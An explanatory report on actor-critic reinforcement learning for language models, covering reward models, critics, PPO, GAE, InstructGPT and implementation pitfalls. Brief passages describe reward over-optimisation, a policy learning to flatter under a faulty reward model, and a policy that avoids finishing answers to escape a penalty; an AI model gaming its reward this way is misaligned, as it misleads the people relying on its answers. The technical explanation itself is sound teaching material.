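# Actor-critic training of language models with learned rewards: methods, published precedents and failure modes

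## What are the policy, the reward model and the critic?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to receive more reward in future. Actor-critic methods are reinforcement learning algorithms with two learned parts: an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward the actor will go on to receive. The algorithm uses the critic's prediction to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. These methods are older than large language models, and much of their early use was in games and robot control.

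Developers apply reinforcement learning to a language model late in its training. The model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, and then learns to imitate good answers written by people. Imitation can only improve the model so far, partly because good answers are expensive to write. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that comparing two answers is often much easier for people than writing an ideal one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human judges therefore compare answers, a second network learns to predict their judgements, and the language model then trains to write answers that the second network scores highly.

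The policy, or actor, is the language model being trained. The reward model is the network that scores finished answers. Many training set-ups add another network, the critic or value model, which predicts the final score while the answer is still incomplete.

### Writing text as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning theory describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rules for moving from one state to the next, and rewards. In *Lecture 3* of a course on RLHF, Lambert maps these terms onto a language model. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. The action is the next token, and the policy is the probability the model gives to each possible next token. Each new token is added to the end of the text, so the state and action fully determine the next state, and all the randomness comes from sampling the policy. The episode ends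 when the model produces an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. One complete answer sampled this way is called a rollout.

Here x is the prompt, y is the finished answer, aₜ is the token chosen at step t, and sₜ is the state just before that choice. The reward R(x, y) usually comes only after the last token, with zero reward for every earlier token.

The return from step t is the sum of all rewards from that step to the end. Most of reinforcement learning applies a discount factor so that distant rewards count for less. Nearly all RLHF code sets this factor to 1. Lambert explains in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the score applies to the whole answer, so there is no principled reason to give early tokens less of it. With no discounting and a single reward at the end, the return is R(x, y) at every position in the answer.

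The value of a state is the expected return from it:

V(sₜ) = E[ R(x, y) | sₜ ]

The value of a partial answer is the average final reward over all the ways the current policy might finish it. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training better critics, notes that if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value is the probability of ending up correct. Value depends on the policy as well as the text, so the same half-written proof might have a value of 0.9 for a strong model and 0.2 for a weak one.

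The advantage of a token is the expected return after choosing it, minus the value of the state in which the policy chose it. Because the next state follows with certainty, the advantage of any token before the last has a simple form when the only reward comes at the end:

A(sₜ, aₜ) = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

For the last token, the actual reward replaces V(sₜ₊₁). The advantage is therefore the change in expected reward that the token brings about. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) explains that a token has no value in isolation, because values belong to states and the same token can help one answer and hurt another.

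Many RLHF methods use a coarser setup that treats the entire answer as one action and the prompt as the only state. This simplifies the mathematics but doesn't identify which part of the answer earned the reward.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Human judges do not hand out scores on a consistent scale, so developers infer the scores from choices. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons of any kind. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the probability of a judge preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between their scores:

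P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Liu and colleagues give an example from a public dataset of human preferences. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The user preferred the second answer. Suppose a reward model gives the second answer a score of 2.0 and the first a score of 0.5 (invented scores). The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the reward model assigns an 82% probability to the user's choice. That probability would be 50% if the difference were 0 and about 95% if it were 3.

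Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

In the example, the loss is about 0.20. If the user had preferred the Zuma answer, the loss would have been about 1.70, and the training step would have moved the two scores much further, in the opposite direction. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. The zero point of a reward model's scale is therefore arbitrary.

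Developers usually build the reward model by replacing a trained language model's output layer with a small one that produces a single number, read at the last token of the answer. Lambert reports that the most common practice is to train for only one pass over the comparisons, because further passes cause overfitting.

Reducing preferences to one number per answer is a strong simplification. *Lecture 8* of the same course traces the justification to von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theorem, which says that a single utility function can represent preferences that satisfy certain axioms, such as transitivity. The preferences used in RLHF largely fail those conditions. They change during labelling, depend on context and framing, and can be circular when the answers are complex. The learned score is a proxy for what people want, and a policy that trains against it for too long can raise the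 score while the answers get worse, a problem called over-optimisation.

The standard precaution is to penalise the policy for moving far from the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. With π for the policy and π₀ for the reference model, it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[ log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) ]

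where the average runs over answers sampled from the policy. The unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. If the policy gives a sampled token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gave it 0.3, that token contributes log 2, or about 0.69 nats. A single contribution can be negative, but the average never is. The full training objective is then the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, where the developer chooses β. In practice many programs charge the penalty token by token, so intermediate tokens do receive a small reward or cost of their own, and the reward model's score still comes at the end.

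### The policy gradient and the baseline

The policy has to change its parameters so that the expected reward rises. Leave the KL penalty aside and take one prompt. The expected reward is a sum over all possible answers:

J = Σ π(y | x) R(x, y)

The gradient of J, written ∇J, gives the direction in which to move the parameters. Only π depends on them. Nobody can enumerate all possible answers, so the gradient needs a form that sampling can estimate. The identity ∇π = π ∇log π supplies it:

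∇J = Σ ∇π(y | x) R(x, y) = Σ π(y | x) R(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) = E[ R(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) ]

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens:

∇J = E[ R(x, y) Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The basic policy gradient method is to sample an answer, score it, and make every token in it more probable in proportion to the score. The calculation doesn't require a gradient of the reward, so the reward can come from a neural network, a person or a program that checks the answer.

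The gradient estimate is correct on average but very noisy. For example, suppose a policy chooses between answers A and B with equal probability, and its only parameter is the log-odds of A. Then ∇log π is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If the reward model scores A at 6 and B at 5, a sample of A gives an update of +3.0 and a sample of B gives −2.5. The average, +0.25, is the correct gradient, but each sample misses it by 2.75. Subtracting 5.5 from both rewards changes the updates to 0.5 × 0.5 for A and −0.5 × −0.5 for B. Both equal +0.25, so the average is unchanged and the noise is gone.

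The subtracted number is a baseline. It can be different in every state, and it leaves the expected gradient alone as long as it does not depend on which token the policy then samples. For a baseline b(s), the extra term in the gradient averages out as follows:

E[ b(s) ∇log π(a | s) ] = b(s) Σ π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) = b(s) Σ ∇π(a | s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The sums run over all possible next tokens. Their probabilities always add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero.

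A good baseline is close to the expected reward from that state, which is the value V(sₜ). The critic is a network that learns to predict V(sₜ), typically another copy of the language model with a single-number output at each token. In the simplest version, its training loss is the squared difference between its prediction at each position and the reward that the finished answer received. Every position in one answer has the same target, but the predictions should still differ between positions, because the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average reward over all the rollouts that pass through a given state, and those averages differ.

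The baseline can use extra information only if that information is independent of the token being evaluated. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave their critic other answers to the same prompt, along with their rewards, which meets this condition. They also tried showing the critic the answer it was evaluating and that answer's reward. The training loss fell to zero because the critic could copy the reward. Subtracting this copy from the reward leaves zero, so the policy gets no signal to learn from.

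### Why the reward model is not the critic

In published usage, the critic is the value model, not the reward model. NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL*, the manual for a widely available training library, describes PPO (proximal policy optimisation, the best-known actor-critic algorithm for language models) as joint training of a policy, the actor, and a value function, the critic. The reward model is outside the learner. Lambert describes it as playing the part of the environment, which supplies rewards in classical reinforcement learning, except that developers have to build the reward model from human preferences. Many accounts of RLHF mistakenly call the reward model "the critic" because it judges finished work, as a critic does in ordinary English, and because both networks are language models that output a number about quality.

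| | Reward model | Critic (value model) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The prompt and a finished answer | The prompt and the answer so far, at every token |
| Training target | Judgements of answers, usually comparisons | The rewards that the policy's own rollouts receive |
| Changes while the policy trains? | Usually no | Usually yes, alongside the policy |
| Defines the goal? | Yes | No |

The last row matters most. Suppose a fault in the reward model adds a point to every flattering answer. The policy will learn to flatter. Now suppose the reward model is sound and the critic overrates every half-written answer that has begun with flattery. The baseline in those states is too high, but it is too high for every possible next token alike, and by the proof above the expected update stays the same. The error costs noise and time. (The protection weakens when an algorithm uses the critic's own later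 predictions in place of observed rewards, a practice called bootstrapping.)

A reward model and a critic can each be used without the other. Wang and colleagues train critics with no reward model, using a program to check the answers to mathematics problems. Other methods use a reward model but no critic, and take the average score of several answers to the same prompt as the baseline.

A reward model has to identify a good answer, while a critic, as Manvi and colleagues put it, has to account for both what earns a high reward and how the policy is likely to continue the answer. As the policy improves, the right prediction for the same half-written answer changes, so the critic normally has to keep training.

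In some systems, the reward model and the critic are hard to tell apart. An outcome reward model predicts at every token whether the answer will prove correct, and its architecture can be identical to a critic's. Lambert distinguishes the two by their training data, which is a fixed set of labelled answers for the outcome reward model and the current policy's rollouts for the critic. In *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a value model in advance on preference data, freeze it, and use it to guide the policy without a separate reward model. They argue that once the preference data are fixed, learning a critic from a reward model adds no new information. In that design the value model defines the goal in place of a reward model, so the last two rows of the table don't hold for it.

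### One answer, token by token

For example, a policy might be asked "What is 17 × 6?" and receive a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The values below are invented, but they behave as true values would.

| Latest words of the answer | Value afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| (prompt only) | 0.80 | |
| "17 × 6 is 10 × 6 plus 7 × 6." | 0.90 | +0.10 |
| "That is 60 + 48," | 0.25 | −0.65 |
| "which makes 108." | 0.15 | −0.10 |
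| "Check: 7 × 6 is 42," | 0.90 | +0.75 |
| "so the answer is 102." | 1.00 | +0.10 |

The value stays above zero after the slip because this policy sometimes catches its own errors. The changes in value add up to 0.20, the final reward minus the value of the bare prompt. A method with only one baseline per prompt would credit every token with +0.20, including the "48". Manvi and colleagues use a similar case to argue for critics, because a good critic penalises the mistake and rewards the correction even though both occur in an answer that ended well.

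If the algorithm instead subtracts the value from the observed reward, the wrong step gets 1 − 0.90 = +0.10 in this rollout and the next step gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75. The difference is again −0.65. Wang and colleagues show that, in general, neighbouring advantages differ by exactly the change in predicted value. The wrong step is still slightly reinforced here because the policy happened to recover. The policy would fail to recover three times in four, and the wrong step's advantage averaged over all continuations is −0.65.

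Researchers can estimate true values by stopping an answer partway through, sampling many continuations and counting how many succeed, though this takes a lot of compute. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) used such estimates to find "pivotal" tokens, where the probability of success rises or falls sharply, and turned them into training data. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) estimated values at every token of mathematical solutions to locate sudden drops, and found that the compute required grows with the square of the length. Real swings can be as large as the invented ones. In one solution that Wang and colleagues examined, the false claim "The only solution is x=0" lowered the estimated probability of success by 0.992, and in another, a correct counting step raised it by 0.430.

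A trained critic only approximates these numbers. The PPO critic that Wang and colleagues tested predicted a rise of 0.036 at the false claim, where the true value fell sharply. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, in preliminary experiments, a PPO critic's predicted value fell when the text reached a contradiction rather than at the earlier step that caused it. In the multiplication example, such a critic's prediction would stay near 0.90 through "60 + 48" and drop only once the check exposed the error.

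## What happens in one step of training?

In each step of PPO, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts. The training program uses the outputs of the other three networks to compute a reward and an advantage for every token, and uses these to adjust the policy and the critic. It then discards the answers and starts the next step with the updated policy. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used 512 answers per step and 256,000 in all to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which works out at 500 steps.

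*Efficient RLHF* (2023), a paper on reducing PPO's memory use, gives the usual starting points for the four networks. The policy and the reference model both start as copies of the supervised model, which is the language model after training to imitate good answers. The critic starts as a copy of the reward model. Training then changes the policy and the critic, while the reference model and the reward model stay fixed.

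Holding all four models at once takes a lot of GPU memory. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) describes an open reproduction of a 2020 OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts. Each machine had eight H100 GPUs, but for the largest policy, with 6.9 billion parameters, the researchers still had to move the reference and reward models out of GPU memory.

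### From one score to a reward for every token

Take an answer only three tokens long, with invented numbers throughout. Once the policy has written it, the reference model reads it and computes the probability it would have given to each token. The log-probability ratio of a token is

kₜ = log π_old(aₜ | sₜ) − log π₀(aₜ | sₜ)

where π_old is the policy as it stood when it wrote the answer. The reward model reads the finished answer and returns a single score, R(x, y). The rewards are then

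rₜ = −β kₜ for every token before the last

r_T = R(x, y) − β k_T for the last token, T

Suppose the three log-ratios are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4, the score is 1.0 and β is 0.1. The first token gets a reward of −0.1 × 0.2 = −0.02. The second gets −0.1 × −0.1 = +0.01, a small bonus, because the policy gave it a slightly lower probability than the reference model did. The third gets 1.0 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.96. The three rewards add up to 0.95, which is the score minus β times the sum of the log-ratios, 0.5 nats.

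Real values of β are often smaller. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02 and Huang and colleagues 0.05. (Experiments disagree about how much the penalty helps.)

Because the penalties are part of the reward, the critic has to predict the final score minus the penalties still to come.

### From rewards to advantages

The critic reads the answer too, and gives a value for the state just before each token. Suppose these are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4. After the last token there is nothing left to earn, so the value there is 0. The program first works out how far each token moved things from the critic's prediction, a quantity called the temporal-difference error:

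δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

For the example:

δ₁ = −0.02 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.08

δ₂ = 0.01 + 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.19

δ₃ = 0.96 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.56

With a perfect critic, these errors would be the true advantages, but δ₂ is negative only because this critic's estimate fell from 0.6 to 0.4. The program could instead ignore the critic's later predictions, add up the rewards received from that token onward and subtract the critic's estimate from just before the token. For the second token, this gives 0.97 − 0.6 = 0.37, which is a noisier estimate because it depends on everything the policy wrote afterwards.

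Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) blends the two:

Âₜ = δₜ + λ δₜ₊₁ + λ² δₜ₊₂ + …

The hat on A marks it as an estimate. (The general formula has γλ in place of λ, where γ is the discount factor, here 1.) A program computes the sum backwards from the end of the answer, because each advantage is the token's own error plus λ times the next token's advantage. With λ = 0.95:

Â₃ = 0.56

Â₂ = −0.19 + 0.95 × 0.56 = 0.342

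Â₁ = 0.08 + 0.95 × 0.342 ≈ 0.405

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability ratio to the reference model | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Reward | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Critic's value before the token | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Advantage at λ = 0 (the temporal-difference error) | 0.08 | −0.19 | 0.56 |
| Advantage at λ = 0.95 | 0.405 | 0.342 | 0.56 |
| Advantage at λ = 1 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.56 |

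The second token's advantage is −0.19 at λ = 0, so the update makes the token less probable. At λ = 0.95 the advantage is 0.342 and the update makes the token more probable, even though the answer, score and critic are the same. The sign changes at a λ of about 0.34. Which sign is right depends on whether the critic judged the state correctly. If the token really did damage the answer's prospects, the positive advantage rewards it for a lucky recovery, as in the multiplication example. If the critic misjudged the state, the negative advantage penalizes a sound token.

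A higher λ reduces how much the critic's error about the state after the second token affects that token's advantage, because only a fraction 1 − λ of the error carries over. Suppose the critic predicts a value of 0.4 before the third token, but the correct value is 0.7. Correcting the prediction raises the second token's advantage by 0.3 at λ = 0 and by only 0.015 at λ = 0.95. At λ = 1 it makes no difference, because the prediction cancels out.

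GAE is also a weighted average of estimates that look different distances ahead. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) gives the derivation. For the first token, looking one step ahead gives 0.08, looking two steps ahead gives −0.02 + 0.01 + 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.11, and looking all the way to the end gives 0.45. At λ = 0.95 the weights are 0.05, 0.0475 and 0.9025, so the weighted average is again 0.405.

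In this short answer, about 90% of the first token's estimate comes from observed rewards, but that share shrinks quickly with length. Huang and colleagues allowed summaries of up to 53 tokens. At that length, the last temporal-difference error, which contains the reward model's score, reaches the first token with a weight of 0.95⁵², or about 0.07, so the outcome affects the first token's estimate mostly through the critic. With λ = 0.99 the weight would be about 0.59. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes training with λ = 0.99 and reports that larger values of λ led to higher rewards. Those rewards were the reward model's own scores, so the finding doesn't establish that the answers were better.

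### The clipped policy update

The simplest update would use each batch for one gradient step and throw it away. Generating answers is costly, so PPO can take several steps on the same batch. After the first of them the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers, and the calculation has to correct for the difference. It does so with a second probability ratio:

ρₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

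Here π is the current policy, partway through the updates. Multiplying each advantage by ρₜ reweights the old samples as if they came from the current policy, which is called importance sampling. At the first gradient step every ratio is 1, so the gradient of ρₜÂₜ is Âₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ), the ordinary policy gradient with the advantage in place of the raw reward.

If the ratio drifts far from 1, the reweighting becomes unreliable and the policy can change destructively. PPO therefore maximises this quantity, averaged over tokens:

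min( ρₜ Âₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âₜ )

The clip function leaves ρₜ unchanged if it is within the range and otherwise replaces it with the nearest limit. Ouyang and colleagues used ε = 0.2 in 2022, as did Huang and colleagues in 2024 and *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), a paper on critics that reason in text before giving a value.

The third token of the example has an advantage of 0.56 and a log-probability ratio of 0.4. If the reference model gives it a probability of 0.20, the policy that wrote the answer gave it about 0.30. If a few gradient steps on this batch raise its probability to 0.39, ρ is 1.3. The unclipped term is then 1.3 × 0.56 = 0.728 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.56 = 0.672. The objective uses the smaller term, 0.672, which stays the same however much further the probability rises. The gradient for this token is therefore zero once its probability passes 0.36.

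The minimum matters when a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction. Updates to other tokens change the same parameters and might push this token's probability down to 0.21, a ratio of 0.7. The unclipped term is then 0.392 and the clipped term 0.448. The minimum is the unclipped term, which still has a gradient, so the update raises the probability again. For a token with a negative advantage, the gradient vanishes once the probability has fallen by more than 20%, but remains if the probability has risen.

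Clipping and the KL penalty both limit how much the policy changes, but clipping measures change from the version that generated the current batch, while the KL penalty measures it from the reference model. The third token has 1.49 times its probability under the reference model, which is outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2, but clipping does not use this ratio. Its comparison starts afresh with each batch, so six batches that each raised the token's probability by a fifth would take it from 0.30 to about 0.90. Of the two, only the KL penalty counteracts this drift.

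Clipping can also have no effect even when the code includes it. Lambert points out that with only one gradient step per batch, every ratio is exactly 1 when the program computes the gradient. He reports that many language-model runs work this way, which leaves the KL penalty as the main restraint. InstructGPT's training split each batch of 512 into eight parts and used each part once, so ratios could differ from 1 from the second part onwards. Huang and colleagues made four passes over every batch. According to Lambert, the Tülu 3 project did the same for its models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, but made only one pass at 405 billion to keep training stable. Many programs log the share of tokens whose ratio falls outside the clipping range. This share overstates how often clipping blocks an update, because it includes tokens whose ratio has moved in the wrong direction, and these still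 receive a gradient.

### The critic's update

The critic trains on the same batch. Its loss for each token is half the squared difference between its prediction and a target:

L_V = ½ ( V(sₜ) − Gₜ )², where Gₜ = Âₜ + V_old(sₜ)

V_old is the prediction the critic made before the update. In the example, the targets at λ = 0.95 are 0.905, 0.942 and 0.96. The critic predicted 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, which are all too low, so the update raises them. The average loss is about 0.099. The targets are partly based on the critic's later predictions, so they include some of its errors. Zheng and colleagues write the loss with the plain sum of later rewards as the target, which would give targets of 0.95, 0.97 and 0.96 in this example.

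Many programs also clip the critic's predictions. Huang and colleagues clipped each prediction to within 0.2 of the old one and used the larger of the clipped and unclipped losses. For the third token, the old prediction was 0.4 and the target is 0.96. If the critic's prediction has already risen to 0.7, the clipped prediction is 0.6, which is further from the target and gives the larger loss. That loss doesn't depend on the current prediction, so this token stops changing the critic until the next batch.

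The program has to treat the advantages as fixed numbers while it updates the policy. Otherwise, the policy's objective would also train the critic, and the easiest way to raise the advantages would be to lower the critic's predictions.

The critic often has a higher learning rate than the policy. InternLM2's training used 1 × 10⁻⁶ for the policy and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the critic, and *Bringing Value Models Back* used the same two rates with its conventional critics. Huang and colleagues used one rate, 3 × 10⁻⁶, for every stage of training to make the work easier to reproduce. A GPT judge still preferred their best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones almost 80% of the time, so tuning the critic's rate separately is evidently not essential on a task with short answers.

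### InstructGPT

InstructGPT is the precedent usually cited for this arrangement. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and built three datasets. They used about 13,000 prompts with example answers to train the supervised model, 33,000 prompts with ranked answers to train the reward model, and 31,000 prompts without human labels for PPO.

Contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, and nine answers yield 36 pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, since each answer appeared in up to eight pairs. They solved this by training on all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging the loss over them. The reward model then had to process each answer only once, which also saved computing time.

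The InstructGPT policies had 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. All three trained with the same 6-billion-parameter reward model and a critic of the same size, which started as a copy of the reward model. Larger reward models could reach a lower validation loss, but training them at 175 billion parameters was less stable, which made them poor starting points for the critic. Running both a reward model and a critic of that size would also have required much more compute. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward models led to equally strong policies.

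The paper calls its environment a "bandit", the term for a task in which the whole answer counts as one decision, although the KL penalty applies at each token. Early versions lost ground on public tests such as SQuAD and DROP, which measure reading comprehension. To counter this, the team mixed in ordinary next-token training on the text used for pretraining. The combined objective is

E[ R(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ] + c E[ log π(z) ]

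where the first average runs over the policy's own answers and the second over pretraining texts z. The paper uses the letter γ for c, which has nothing to do with discounting, and sets it to 27.8. The extra term made little difference to how often the contractors preferred the answers. Zheng and colleagues later saw the same pattern in a Chinese model: PPO lowered its score on an exam-style test called C-Eval, and mixing in pretraining text recovered much of the loss.

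The reward model often failed to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the held-out group's choices correctly 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose choices had been in the training data and 50% for guessing. The small gap between the first two figures is evidence that the models had learned more than the habits of particular people. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so much of the remaining error reflected real disagreement about which answer was better.

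A reward model of this quality was enough to change the policy greatly. Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85 ± 3% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. The 85% reflects the effect of the entire procedure, part of which came from imitating human answers. In the paper's charts, the supervised model is already well ahead of GPT-3, and the PPO models are ahead of the supervised model.

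Later evidence suggests that a more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced a benchmark for reward models, used a range of them to train policies with PPO. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Results were much worse when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on a different range of prompts. In those cases, even top-scoring reward models often failed to help. InstructGPT avoided the first mismatch, because its reward model and policies all came from the GPT-3 family.

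### Implementation choices that change the result

The formulas leave several decisions to the programmer, and open reproductions have found that some of them matter.

A reward model's score is valid only at the token that marks the end of the text. The network produces a number at every position, but training adjusts only the one at that token. In one summary that Huang and colleagues examined, the numbers before the end marker ranged from about −7 to just above 0, and the valid score at the marker was 0.65. The numbers before the marker were almost always negative in every model they examined. An answer that is cut off at the length limit has no end marker and therefore no valid score. Huang and colleagues gave such answers a fixed reward of −1, a rule they inferred from OpenAI's earlier code and from the behaviour of its released model, whose summaries always ended within the limit.

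The −1 works as a penalty only if finished answers usually score above −1. This isn't guaranteed, because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. If typical answers scored −5, the policy would usually get a higher reward by never finishing. Ouyang et al. and Huang et al. both shifted the reward model's scores before PPO so that human-written answers averaged 0.

A mistake in data preparation can also cause the end marker to go missing. Programs pad short texts to a common length, and many use the end marker as the padding. The supervised stage then ignores the real end markers along with the padding, so the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend a separate padding token.

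The evidence on how to initialize the critic is mixed. A critic copied from the reward model starts with a network already trained to score quality, but its outputs before the end marker are the meaningless negative numbers just described. If the critic predicts −5 where the true value is about 1, almost every token appears much better than expected, and the first updates are mostly noise. InternLM2's developers compared critics copied from the reward model with critics copied from the supervised model. The reward-model copies had higher losses at first but lower ones after about 20 iterations, and the policy earned higher rewards with them. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly released models, compared ways to initialize the critic when a program that checks answers supplies the rewards. A critic copied from a general reward model gave the best results on GSM8K, a set of school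 mathematics problems, and the best average over all the report's tests. Zheng and colleagues found that initializing from the reward model and from the supervised model led to similar results.

The last two of those teams used different tasks, rewards and models, so their findings may not conflict. There is more agreement about training the critic before the policy. The InternLM2 team froze the policy for the first 50 iterations while the critic trained. Zheng and colleagues trained the critic until its loss was close to zero before updating the policy, and found that later training was steadier. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) reported that training the critic first stopped answer length from collapsing when models wrote long chains of reasoning.

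The policy also needs a good starting point. When Zheng and colleagues skipped the supervised stage and applied PPO directly to a pretrained model, its language ability deteriorated badly.

Many programs also normalise the advantages in each group of answers by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If the three tokens of the example were the entire group, the advantages of 0.405, 0.342 and 0.56 would become about −0.34, −1.02 and 1.36. The update would then make the first two tokens less probable, whereas without normalisation it would make all three more probable. In practice the group contains thousands of tokens and the mean is much closer to a neutral baseline, but the update still depends on which other answers are in the group.

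Rescaling the rewards has less predictable effects. Huang and colleagues divided the rewards by their standard deviation without moving their mean. The resulting models wrote shorter summaries, and the GPT judge preferred them less often, but this gap largely disappeared when the summaries compared were of equal length. Zheng and colleagues found that dividing by the standard deviation alone did not stabilize training, but that also subtracting the mean and cutting off extreme values did help. Limiting the advantages had a similar effect, so they advise applying the limit to the rewards. Most of these comparisons used a 7-billion-parameter model, a subset of the Chinese data and runs that stopped early, so they are better evidence about stability than about the quality of the final answers.

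Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the same policy gives the same token a different probability each time it processes the text. The ratio ρₜ is then no longer 1 at the first gradient step, even though the policy hasn't changed, and the KL penalty also contains random errors. Huang and colleagues switched dropout off in all their models.

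## Which published reinforcement learning methods does this follow?

The training step described above draws on about four decades of research, most of it on problems that don't involve text. The actor-critic pairing comes from work on a control problem, the update rules come mainly from work on games and simulated robots, and the learned reward comes from experiments where people compared short clips of behaviour.

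### From pole balancing to PPO

Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) built a system that learned to balance a pole hinged to a cart by pushing the cart. Its only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell too far or the cart hit the end of its track, often long after the push that caused the failure. An associative search element chose the pushes, and an adaptive critic element learned to predict failure, so a change in the critic's prediction gave an immediate evaluation of the latest push. That evaluation was a temporal-difference error, written δₜ above.

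The basic policy gradient comes from *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992). Its REINFORCE rule is the same update, with a baseline, that was derived earlier in this report. Williams proved that on average this update never points away from higher expected reward. The paper also covers episodes of several steps with one reward at the end, which almost exactly matches the language-model case. The theory gave no basis for choosing between baselines, although Williams noted a general belief that an estimate of the coming reward worked best.

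*Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning With Function Approximation* (Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, 1999) showed theoretically that the gradient can use a learned approximation of the expected return, or of the advantage, in place of the observed return. If the approximation meets certain conditions, the gradient stays unbiased and the policy converges to a local optimum.

Konda and Tsitsiklis independently proved convergence in the same year, in *Actor-Critic Algorithms*, for methods in which the critic learns faster than the actor. The ratio of the actor's step size to the critic's shrinks towards zero, so the policy is nearly stationary relative to the critic's updates. The guarantee is strongest for a critic trained with the equivalent of λ = 1. For lower values, they could show only that the gradient becomes small when λ is close enough to 1. They still expected lower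 values to work better in practice because the estimates are less noisy.

InternLM2's developers followed the same principle when they gave the critic five times the policy's learning rate. The guarantee doesn't apply to their setup because it assumes a linear critic and a policy learning rate that shrinks relative to the critic's. They used a neural network as the critic and kept the ratio fixed. Theorists have since studied PPO, the algorithm developers use, as in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026).

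Konda and Tsitsiklis also noted that a critic accumulates information over many episodes, whereas REINFORCE estimates each gradient from scratch. Methods that use the average score of several answers as a baseline resemble REINFORCE in this respect, since they discard the average after each step.

Mnih and colleagues scaled up actor-critic training with deep networks in 2016. Their method, A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), ran many copies of a game in parallel and updated a shared network from each copy without waiting for the others. A2C, the synchronous version, waits for all the copies and then makes one update. Language-model training follows the A2C pattern, with a batch of prompts in place of a batch of games.

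Schulman and colleagues developed the remaining parts. In 2015 they introduced GAE and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which caps the average KL divergence between the policy before and after each update. Enforcing that cap takes a lot of computation, and in 2017 they replaced it with PPO's clipping.

### Learned rewards and text

Bahdanau and colleagues trained a translation model with a critic in 2016. The reward was BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The human translation was an input to the critic but not to the actor. The critic estimated a value for every possible next token, and the actor's update used all of these estimates, not just the one for the sampled token. They first trained the actor by imitation, then trained the critic while holding the actor fixed, a precaution that PPO users later rediscovered.

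BLEU needs a reference translation and measures quality crudely. Christiano and colleagues (2017) instead learned the reward from people, who compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They trained a network, the reward model, on these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, and trained the policy on its scores with TRPO or A2C. They kept updating the reward model with new comparisons while the policy trained. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand.

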